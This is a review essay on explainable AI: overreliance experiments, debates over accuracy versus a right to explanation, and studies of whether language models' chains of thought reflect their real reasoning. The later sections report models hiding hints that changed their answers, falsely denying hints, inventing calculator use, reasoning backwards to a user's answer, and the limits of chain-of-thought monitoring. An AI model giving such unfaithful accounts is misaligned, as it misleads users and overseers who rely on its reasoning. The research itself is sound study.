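Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people who overrely on an AI are often making a reasonable choice about effort. They can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer, or accept it, and they weigh the effort of each against the consequences of a mistake. For example, few people send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss, because a mistake would matter more than the effort saved.

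In an invented example, a program is wrong about one loan application in ten, and each mistake that gets through gives the officer 200 minutes of extra work later. Accepting every recommendation therefore adds an average of 20 minutes of work per application. The officer can catch every mistake by either reviewing the file or checking the explanation.

| Application | Time to review the file | Time to check the explanation | Best choice without explanation | Best choice with explanation |
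|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple | 10 min | 8 min | review | check |
| complicated | 60 min | 8 min | accept blindly | check |
| complicated, with a long explanation | 60 min | 50 min | accept blindly | accept blindly |

On the simple application, the explanation saves two minutes but prevents no mistakes, because the officer would have caught them anyway. It prevents mistakes only in the second row, where the task is hard and checking is easy. If the penalty for each mistake rose to 1,000 minutes, accepting blindly would lose an average of 100 minutes, so even a full review of a complicated file would be worthwhile.

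Vasconcelos and colleagues think earlier experiments mostly resembled the third row. When an AI answers a question about a passage and explains its answer in several sentences, reading the explanation takes about as much effort as answering the question. When an AI estimates the calories in a meal by listing the calories in each ingredient, the user has several estimates to check instead of one.

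They tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, people overrelied on the AI equally with and without explanations, as in most earlier work. In harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, and did so more when they were easier to understand. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them more money. The last study measured how much money an explanation was worth to people, and found that it was worth more in harder mazes and when it was easier to follow.

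This is the best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance without forcing people to stop and think. It also fits the DARPA teams' finding that explanations helped only when a task was hard enough. But mazes are an unusually favourable case, because anyone can trace the route an AI has drawn and see whether it runs into a wall. A bar chart that attributes most of a prediction to someone's occupation is quick to read, but the reader can't use it to check whether the person earns more than $50,000.

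An explanation therefore has to give the user something to verify, not just save time. The user also has to know, or be able to find out, something that the AI got wrong. Zhang's workers lacked that knowledge, while people who read the book reviews often had it.

The explanation given to Anna's loan officer meets these conditions, because Anna's documents would show within a minute that the program had the wrong date. If the program had refused her because of her missed payment, which was real, the officer could have confirmed it just as quickly but still wouldn't have known whether she would repay the loan.

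## Whether proven accuracy can replace explanation, 2017–2026

Adding explanations to an AI's advice barely improved people's decisions in Haag's analysis. Some philosophers and physicians conclude that hospitals should focus on testing systems for accuracy and use the most accurate one, even if nobody can explain its outputs. Others think institutions with power over people owe them reasons, however accurate their systems are.

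### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Physicians prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for over half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London argued from such cases in 2019 that medicine should not hold AI to a standard that medicine itself doesn't meet. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, quotes London's conclusion that putting explainability ahead of accuracy is unwarranted where doctors know little about the underlying causes. A less accurate system leaves more patients undiagnosed or sends them for needless tests.

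A convincing explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a doctor can be justified in trusting a program's chemotherapy dose because the program is reliable, without knowing how it arrived at the dose. They count a program as reliable only if it scores well on tests, its developers built and maintained it by sound methods, and its output is a sensible basis for the decision. A program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces would not qualify even if it scored well, because experts don't accept facial structure as a sign of criminality. Experts can raise that objection only if they know what the program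 bases its ratings on, so this standard still requires some explanation.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reached a similar position because they considered the available explanations weak. A heat map over a chest X-ray may highlight the right part of the lung without showing what the model found there, and a doctor is likely to assume the model found what the doctor would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues would prefer that hospitals validate models thoroughly on varied groups of patients.

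The comparison with drugs is fair only if the testing is comparable. Researchers test a drug by giving it to some patients and not others, then seeing who does better. Developers often test a model by checking its answers against stored records, which doesn't show whether patients benefit when doctors use it. London accepts this, and wants hospitals to adopt a system only after trials against standard care, with approval limited to the tasks tested. Unlike a drug, a model may also change every few months as the company retrains it.

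### A higher standard for machines than for people

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that many demands for explainable AI rest on a double standard. A judge or loan officer gives reasons in everyday terms, such as beliefs and goals, and nobody asks what happened in their brain. People who insist on seeing an algorithm's inner workings are therefore asking for something they never get from each other.

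Human explanations may be wrong even in everyday terms. In one of the experiments that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

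In other experiments, people's accounts of what had influenced them closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had only read about the situation. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer their reasons from common beliefs about what influences such choices. An explanation produced this way is faithful when the real cause is obvious. A loan officer who says "too much debt" may well be correct, but the officer's confidence is poor evidence of that.

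These findings make it hard to defend human decisions on the grounds that people can explain themselves accurately, but giving reasons can still be useful. An appeal court can check a judge's written reasons against the law and the evidence, whatever actually moved the judge. Buijsman suggests that people probably developed the habit of explaining important decisions because it helps others decide whether to agree. Stating a reason also creates an expectation that it will be applied consistently. If a bank tells one applicant that it refuses anyone with debts above £20,000, the next applicant with the same debts can question any exception it has made for someone else.

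There are also reasons to ask more of a machine than of a person. A fault in a model can affect every customer of the bank, while one officer's unconscious bias affects that officer's customers. The bank can also test the model by running it again with only the address changed, which it can't do with an officer who has already read the file.

### What people need reasons for

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) starts with a case in Washington, D.C. In 2009 the city set out to improve its schools and brought in IMPACT, a complex, proprietary model that scored teachers. The city used the scores in deciding whom to fire. Teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

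Vredenburgh argues that people have a strong interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. They need to have a say in the rules that govern them, plan how to meet them, and get mistakes and unfair treatment corrected. This interest is strongest in institutions that people can't realistically avoid. Even if IMPACT had identified bad teachers perfectly, a teacher who didn't know what it measured couldn't have worked out how to improve her score.

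She wants institutions to outline their rules and give the reasons for them, which is close to what Clancey and Swartout meant by justification. She doesn't ask for a trace of each decision. To help people plan, she also wants institutions to tell them what generally leads to the outcomes the rules reward, such as what helps borrowers repay.

Nisbett and Wilson's findings therefore do little to weaken her argument. A school can state and defend its rule for dismissing teachers without knowing what the principal was thinking, but the stated rule must be the one the school actually applies.

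A general description of how a system works can be enough to reveal its mistakes. An Australian program for detecting welfare overpayments spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits in the second. The program would assume they had earned $1,000 every fortnight and might demand the benefits back. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could see the mistake without an explanation of their own case.

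The example favours Vredenburgh because the method fits in one sentence. For complex models, she relies partly on simpler copies with explicit rules. Like TREPAN's trees, such a copy sometimes disagrees with the original, and the people affected would then be planning around a rule that didn't apply to them.

Knowing that a factor affected a decision is often not enough. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was turned down for all of them after taking personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh thinks few applicants without a lawyer in the family would have seen anything to object to. To do so, they would have needed to know why the employers considered the test relevant to the job.

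Selbst and Barocas (2018) make the related argument that nobody can judge whether the basis for a decision is acceptable without knowing what it is. They add that seeing a model's rule may not be enough, because learned models use correlations that don't always make sense to people, so they also want developers to document why they built the model as they did. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, explain why a feature attribution can't replace such a record. An input gets a large weight because it helped the model predict accurately in training, but it is up to the people who chose the data and the goal to justify using it. A company can keep good records of those choices even if its model is a black box.

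### Doubts about a general right

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) consider several versions of the right, including a right to have a particular decision explained and a right to a general account of an automated system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to fulfil, or a poor way to get what people need. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar uses of science in public policy.

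Anna's case partly supports Karlan and Kugelberg, because she could have found the false moving date by reading her file, without an explanation of the formula. Behm's case is harder for them, because his file may have contained nothing false. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to one.

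Others doubt that systems can deliver what a right would require. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that the explanations people have moral reasons to want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, show with a simple model that an explanation can fail even when both sides are honest and capable. The explainer has to find an idea that the listener already knows and build on it. If the explainer's ideas are all connected, the average number of attempts is

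N / (K + 1),

where N is the number of ideas the explainer has and K is the number the listener shares. With 100 ideas and 4 in common, it takes 20 attempts on average. With 19 in common it takes 5. A patient in a short appointment may sensibly give up before then and simply trust the doctor. Truong and colleagues consider trust an inferior substitute, because people can't adapt or pass on knowledge they have taken on trust.

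Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue that informed self-advocacy can't support a general right to explanation, because some good decisions depend on criteria that nobody could have listed beforehand. For example, a hiring committee may meet a candidate with a valuable skill it hadn't thought to ask for. If the committee had to follow a checklist, candidates could verify its reasons more easily, but it might hire someone worse. Cordasco and Véliz still think that institutions sometimes owe people a full explanation for the sake of legality, fairness or trust.

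Vredenburgh's position is closer to theirs than it first appears. She would rule out opaque procedures where the stakes are high, the decision harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, and they have no chance to learn how to comply. For benefits such as a job, a more abstract explanation may be enough. If banks had to use several different scoring models, she thinks a detailed explanation of any one of them would matter less. She would also give people free expert help, much as welfare offices once assigned caseworkers. She concedes that people who are refused a benefit can't use an explanation to overturn the refusal if there is no appeal.

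### Accurate systems and accurate decisions

Buijsman challenges London by London's own standard, which is results. He points out that a person usually makes the final decision when a high-risk system is used, so an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. In one study he cites, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than people working alone, who were right 55.5% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

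In another study, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters given an 85% accurate AI did worse than those given a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

Buijsman thinks good explanations would help people rely on such systems appropriately. He accepts that the methods tested so far mostly haven't done so, and thinks this is because they don't give people a real understanding of the system. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues partly support him. But the figures from the hotel study also support a conclusion he doesn't want, because if everyone had simply accepted the AI's answers, they would have been right 86% of the time.

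He concedes that if an opaque system leads to better decisions despite these problems, his argument from results gives no reason to prefer a less accurate one that people can explain. He then adds the arguments from self-advocacy and autonomy, and proposes that the final decision needs explaining, not the AI. A hospital could follow this proposal by using an opaque program to point a radiologist to parts of a scan to recheck. The radiologist would decide from what is visible there, and could explain the diagnosis to the patient without mentioning the program.

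*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* gives a more practical reason to value explanations. Clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box, and a black box they ignore won't help patients. But this is a reason to find out what clinicians actually do. If a good trial record persuades them to use the black box, this argument for explanations no longer applies.

### Hurricane forecasts

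In October 2026 Hurricane Isaias struck the coast near Destin, Florida. According to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, conventional models had at first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's AI model had forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the beginning. Conventional models solve equations for the movement of air and heat, whereas the AI model learned from large amounts of weather data.

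One storm is weak evidence, but forecasters can score a model on many. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Every forecast names a place and a time, and within days forecasters can measure how far off it was. The forecast doesn't change the storm's path, so the record measures only the model's skill.

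This case supports London's argument about as strongly as any case could. People can know how often the model has been right without knowing why it predicted that the storm would hit the Panhandle. A mayor who orders an evacuation can also give residents a good reason, namely that the models with the best record predict that the storm will hit their coast.

The US National Hurricane Center still doesn't follow any one model. Dan Brown, its head of operations, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next. Specialists compare the models, use their experience to decide which best fit a given storm, and check them against aircraft and satellite data on its current structure. An explanation of a model's output might add little to these checks.

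### Diagnoses

Diagnosis is a harder test of London's argument. Suppose an AI system and a group of physicians assess the same 100 very hard cases. The system correctly diagnoses 83 of them, and the physicians correctly diagnose 36 on average.

The system would miss 17 diagnoses and the physicians would miss 64, a difference large enough to make London's point about harm hard to dismiss. A hospital that rejected the system because nobody could explain it would need a strong reason to accept 47 more missed diagnoses.

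An explanation might help a physician catch some of the 17 wrong diagnoses, but it could also lead the physician to reject correct ones. A physician who corrected a quarter of the wrong diagnoses and overruled 5% of the right ones would gain about four correct diagnoses and lose about four. Physicians who are right in only 36% of such cases on their own may find it hard to do better. A further test, such as a biopsy, would often be a better check than an explanation.

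Such a test would be weaker evidence about ordinary care than the hurricane record is about forecasting. The researchers already know the answers to their test cases, but in a clinic, a patient with the wrong diagnosis may get better anyway or go to another doctor, and the first doctor may never hear of the mistake. Treatment also changes what happens to patients, which is why the pneumonia models rated asthmatics as low-risk. A hospital would need to follow real patients long enough to find out whether those whose doctors use the system do better.

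A patient considering a risky operation may also reasonably want to know which findings point to the disease and what else those findings could mean. Once the system has suggested the diagnosis, a physician can often explain this from medical knowledge. The explanation doesn't have to describe how the system reached the diagnosis, as long as the physician doesn't present it as if it did.

### Slow feedback, new conditions and unfairness

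A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the bank lends to 700, and 665 of them repay. The bank was right about 95% of its loans, but it doesn't know how many of its 300 refusals were correct. Its accuracy across all 1,000 decisions could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%.

An explanation wouldn't fill this gap. The bank could learn more by lending to a random sample of the people its model rejects, though it would lose money on some of those loans. A readable model would let an expert notice an absurd rule before the bank had applied it for years.

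New conditions cause a similar problem, since a record of accuracy covers only the conditions in which it was collected. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway. Engineers usually discover such mistakes only by seeing them happen. Forecasters would notice within a season if a hurricane model stopped working, but a bank whose model was trained on years of low interest rates might notice only when customers stopped repaying their loans.

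Accuracy does least to settle complaints of unfairness, though some of these complaints can go forward without an explanation. Krishnan (2020), whom Buijsman discusses, argues that comparing results between groups is enough to detect discrimination. Vredenburgh cites a rule of thumb of this kind that US regulators use for hiring. If an employer hires 30 of every 100 men who apply and 21 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's. This is below the regulators' 80% threshold, so the employer may have to justify its procedure.

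The comparison shows that the employer has something to justify, but the justification has to include what it measured and why. The address term in the formula at Anna's bank lowered younger people's scores, though it may also have made the bank's predictions more accurate. A younger applicant can accept all the bank's accuracy figures and still think it wrong to penalise people for moving house.

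### What would settle the dispute

London and Ghassemi's group should be willing to change their minds if trials show that patients do better when doctors use a slightly less accurate system with good explanations. Buijsman has already said that his argument from results would fail if an opaque system led to better final decisions. The disagreement is therefore mostly about facts, and hospitals could resolve it one task at a time by comparing patients' outcomes over several years.

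Karlan and Kugelberg's claim that explanations are rarely the only safeguard can also be tested. Researchers could collect decisions that courts or companies later reversed and find out what exposed each mistake, such as the person's own file, a comparison between groups, a rerun of the model or a stated reason. If many of the mistakes were discovered only because of a stated reason, the case for a right to explanation would be much stronger.

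Vredenburgh thinks no level of accuracy is enough, because a teacher who can't learn how to keep her job has a complaint even if the model is right about her. Vredenburgh would have to concede if people could plan and appeal just as well without explanations, or if explanations were a greater burden than anyone could reasonably accept. Selbst and Barocas's point is harder to test like this, because whether a bank may count a recent move against someone is a moral question. People can't argue about it until the bank tells them that it does this.

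## Language models that state their own reasons, 2022–2026

A language model can answer almost any why-question in fluent English. MYCIN answered only the kinds of question its builders had written routines for, and SHAP produces numbers that someone has to interpret. A loan officer who uses a language model can ask why it recommends refusing Anna, object to the reply, and ask again in simpler words. Moore and Swartout's 1989 system could do a small part of this, but it had to plan every answer.

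To explain a conclusion, MYCIN searched its history tree for the rules it had used. A language model writes an explanation the way it writes any other text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each to fit the text so far. It has learned from its training text what explanations of refused loans look like, so it can write a plausible one whether or not that explanation describes how it arrived at its recommendation.

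### Reasons before the answer and after it

In 2022 Wei and colleagues showed that language models solve hard problems much more often if they first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a typical model works out the third side, √(25 + 144) = 13, and then adds 5 + 12 + 13 = 30.

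Every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. When it adds up the sides, it can use the 13 it has just written, so the chain of thought can help produce the answer. If the model instead answers "30" at once and the user then asks how it got that, it may write the same steps, but they can't have influenced the answer because they came after it. They are an after-the-fact explanation, even though the same model wrote them.

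A chain of thought doesn't always influence the model's answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises the evidence. Emmons and colleagues found that written reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to get the answer right. But Boppana and colleagues found that a model may go on writing long after it has settled on an answer. A model that can find a perimeter without writing anything down may produce the steps only because people expect to see them.

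Barez and colleagues set out three requirements for a faithful chain of thought. Each step has to matter, so that replacing it with its opposite could change the answer. The answer has to depend on the stated steps rather than on something else. The steps also have to include every important cause, though not every calculation inside the network. They would like the reasoning to be logically sound as well, but they accept that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning correctly.

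### Planting a hint

Nobody can simply read off the true cause of a language model's answer, so researchers supply one themselves. The most common test works like this:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers ask it again, adding a hint that points to a different answer. For example, they might write that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, they conclude that the hint changed its answer. They set aside the cases where it keeps its first answer or switches to something else.
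4. They count how many of the remaining chains of thought mention the hint.

If the hint changes 100 answers and the model mentions it in 60 of those cases, the score is 60%. The same test would work on a model that advises on loans. Researchers could add a colleague's note to Anna's file guessing that she is a bad risk. If the recommendation changes from approval to refusal and the model writes only about her missed payment, its explanation omits the note that changed the recommendation.

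Turpin and colleagues published an early version of the test in 2023. In some trials they suggested an answer outright. In others, they put the correct option in the same position in every worked example before the question. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and argued in detail for the wrong answers.

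*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Young (2026) reports its main results in *Lie to Me*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When further training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it used them more often but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were also longer than those that mentioned it, so readers can't assume that a longer chain of thought discloses more of what influenced the answer.

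Young then tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions and six types of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. The lowest score for any model was 39.7% and the highest 89.9%. Size made little difference, since two models with 32 billion parameters each scored 56.3% and 81.0%. The type of hint mattered a good deal:

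| What the hint claims | Share of changed answers in which the model acknowledges it |
|---|---|
| the model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| a Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% |
| the automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

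Models disclose hints most often when the hints involve breaking rules, which may be reassuring. But a loan officer is more likely to influence a model by mentioning a respected colleague's opinion, and models left that kind of hint out of their explanations almost half the time.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. He also tried a method that first searched for telltale words and accepted any chain of thought containing them. With that method, the score for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. A model can write that a professor favours C, say it will check, and then argue for C as if the professor's view had played no part. Whether that counts as openness depends partly on how openness is defined.

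Young's score for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. He thinks the scores differ because his hints were more explicit and his criteria were broader, and possibly because the model had changed. The difference makes it hard to say whether models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

Users often see only the final answer, because many products hide or shorten the chain of thought. In a rougher keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap. In 55.4% of the cases where a hint had changed the answer, the model acknowledged the hint only in the chain of thought, and in 11.8% it did so in neither text. Leaving out the hint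 removes the reader's best reason to doubt a wrong answer, even though any short answer has to omit most of what led to it.

Some models made false statements about the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which a model stated that it saw no hints in the question and then gave the hinted answer.

### Leaving a cause out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with a false one. A network runs a huge number of steps in parallel, and a few sentences can describe only some of them. They repeated the test on three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the chains of thought failed it. They then examined the failures in other ways.

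The first test replaced each chain of thought with three dots and had the model answer again. If the answer changed, the written reasoning must have contributed to the original one. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the settings tested, and in 60% for one combination of model and hint. The second test adjusted the model's weights to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For one model, at least half of the chains of thought that could be tested this way contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

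A hint can therefore act through reasoning that doesn't mention it. The professor's opinion may lead a model to look for arguments for C, and those arguments may then lead it to answer C. This is good evidence that such chains of thought often influence the answer, so a developer could learn something from them about which step to correct.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question 128 times, and calculated the chance that at least one of several attempts would mention the hint. The chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 attempts for the model Gemma and the professor hint. They take this as a sign that the models had left out the hint for lack of space. More attempts made little difference for two less conspicuous kinds of hint.

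The 90% figure is less encouraging than it looks. Suppose a model mentions the hint in only 13% of its attempts. The chance that it does so at least once in 16 attempts is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

Someone who asks once and reads one explanation would still miss the hint 87% of the time.

In Miller's terms, the foil in the hint test is the answer the model gave without the hint, so a good explanation should mention the hint. Users who don't know about the hint can't ask about it. If an applicant wants to contest a refusal caused by a colleague's note, an explanation that omits the note could mislead her as much as a false one.

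Barez and colleagues describe other gaps between a model's written and actual reasoning that don't involve hints. A model may calculate a triangle's third side as 16, then use the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the correction. A careful reader can catch this because the steps contradict each other, but can't detect a hidden shortcut by reading if the written steps are consistent and the answer is right.

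Many researchers rely on chains of thought anyway. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 chain-of-thought papers from April 2024 to June 2025. In 21.7% of the papers, the main method or a safety claim depended on the chain of thought showing how the model really reasoned. Fourteen of the 35 papers on medical AI relied on such a claim about interpretability.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

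Researchers have to look inside the network to find a hidden shortcut. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They first trained a second network to imitate Haiku's internal steps, using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at any time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6.

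For a given question, the researchers then traced which features had activated which others on the way to the answer. They pruned the resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, to its most important parts. Because the graph describes an imitation of the original model, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing or swapping features in the original and checking whether the output changed as expected from the graph.

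Asked for 36 + 59 in one word, the model answered 95. The graph showed two paths running in parallel:

```
rough path:  about 36 + about 60       → sum is near 92
exact path:  ends in 6 + ends in 9     → sum ends in 5
together:    near 92 and ends in 5     → 95
```

The exact path uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, much as people do. The rough path estimates the total without working out each digit.

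The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Pupils learn this method at school, but the graph contained no step that carried a 1.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to describe addition separately. Training adjusted its weights until it added correctly, by whatever method worked, while it learned to describe addition by imitating people's written descriptions. Nothing in this process required the description to match the method. The model's account resembles those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who also gave the reasons people would expect.

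The model's explanation would be right for a child who wants to learn addition. Like the reconstructive explanations of the 1990s, it justifies the result without describing how the program reached it. A developer trying to find out why the model sometimes adds wrongly would look for a fault in a carrying step that the model doesn't perform.

The two-path account has some support beyond this one sum. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active when the model filled in the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The correct year was 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998.

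Other teams have found different methods in other networks, none of them like the one taught in school. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* proposes that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by a kind of rotation. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a module that works with remainders. To add 6 and 8, the module computes in parallel the remainders of the sum when divided by 2, 5 and 10. These are 0, 4 and 4, which all fit 14.

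### Checking longer reasoning against the inside

The model explained 36 + 59 after giving the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also examined chains of thought and found both faithful and unfaithful ones. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and the graph showed that it had computed this. It still reached 8 when the researchers suggested wrong answers.

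They also gave it a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't compute this cosine directly. In one version, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In another, the user claimed to have worked out that the final answer was 4. The model then wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had worked backwards by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model produced a chain of thought that led to each of them.

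With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so someone who checked the model's answer of 0.8 might well have accepted it as rounded. The chain of thought looked like ordinary arithmetic, and only the graph and the repeated trials showed where the number came from.

A reason given afterwards can also be correct. In one medical example, a woman 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the right ribs. The model recommended asking about disturbed vision, and then explained that her symptoms suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question did not include the word preeclampsia, but features for it were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead recommended asking about loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem. The reason the model gave had therefore helped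 to determine its original recommendation.

The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are from that quarter. Even those examples show only a small fraction of what happens in the network. The graphs can't explain why the model paid attention to the user's suggested answer. The researchers also began with a good idea of what they might find, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have.

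### Training models to know themselves

Even if a model's reports about itself imitate human explanations, they might sometimes depend on its actual internal state. Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), which Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists as evidence that language models can introspect. He recorded the pattern of internal activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

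The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, noticed and correctly named the injected concept in only about 20% of trials, but it hardly ever reported one when nothing had been injected. Guessing could not produce this result, so some of its reports depended on its internal state. Still, noticing a concept is a much simpler task than explaining which facts led to a decision.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tried to improve such reports by training. The researchers used existing methods to find out, for example, what a feature represents or which words in a prompt had influenced the output. They then trained models to give these results in words when asked. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could also answer questions they hadn't seen before. A model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model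 learned to explain it, even a more capable one. This suggests that a model can use its own internal activity when it describes itself.

Most training of this kind has used planted hints. The method in *CRoS* (2026) makes models mention hints more often in their chains of thought. In the paper's examples, a model trained by an earlier method and one trained with CRoS both adopt the hinted wrong answer, but only the CRoS model names the hint, which helps a reader who checks the reasoning.

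Success with hints may not carry over to ordinary questions. One method that Hase and Potts tested in 2026 gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on a more general set of questions. Zaman and Srivastava warn that training models to pass hint tests may teach them to mention hints without making the rest of their reasoning more faithful.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore looked for unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a short program that contained a function for choosing random numbers. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually wrote that it returned 2 to 9. The inputs' names, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

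An AI system found thousands of such cases by flagging surprising responses, editing each prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred. This gave the researchers claims they knew to be true or false, such as "renaming the inputs would change your description". They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15.

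They then trained models to judge such claims about their own responses. The models became much better at judging new cases, including cases from a different source of prompts and from standard hint tests. Training them to write full explanations gave weaker and more mixed results. A user who asks "why?" wants to hear about a cause they haven't thought of, and naming such a cause is apparently harder to teach than making a yes-or-no prediction.

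Developers can edit the prompt and see what happens, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended, so they don't need the model's prediction. A full investigation by Karvonen's system costs about $1 to $2, which a developer can easily afford for an important fault.

### Explanations for oversight

People overseeing an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, have a different use for its reasoning, which is to monitor the agent. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Chains of thought are part of that evidence. Often, one AI system checks what another writes and does, and calls in a person or stops the task if something looks wrong.

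In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended developing chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other methods, while warning that it misses some misbehaviour and may not keep working. Monitoring doesn't require a complete explanation. If an AI agent at a bank writes that it is about to delete customer records to make an error message disappear, a monitor can stop it, whatever else the agent has left out. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, similarly argue that chains of thought can be very informative for monitoring even when they aren't fully faithful. Barez and colleagues also want developers to keep using them for monitoring.

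A harmless-looking chain of thought is much weaker evidence. In the hint tests, models often changed their answers without writing down why. An agent could likewise act on something it never mentions, so a monitor could find nothing suspicious even when something is wrong.

The method also works only while models reason in writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better after their initial training also reason better without a chain of thought. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

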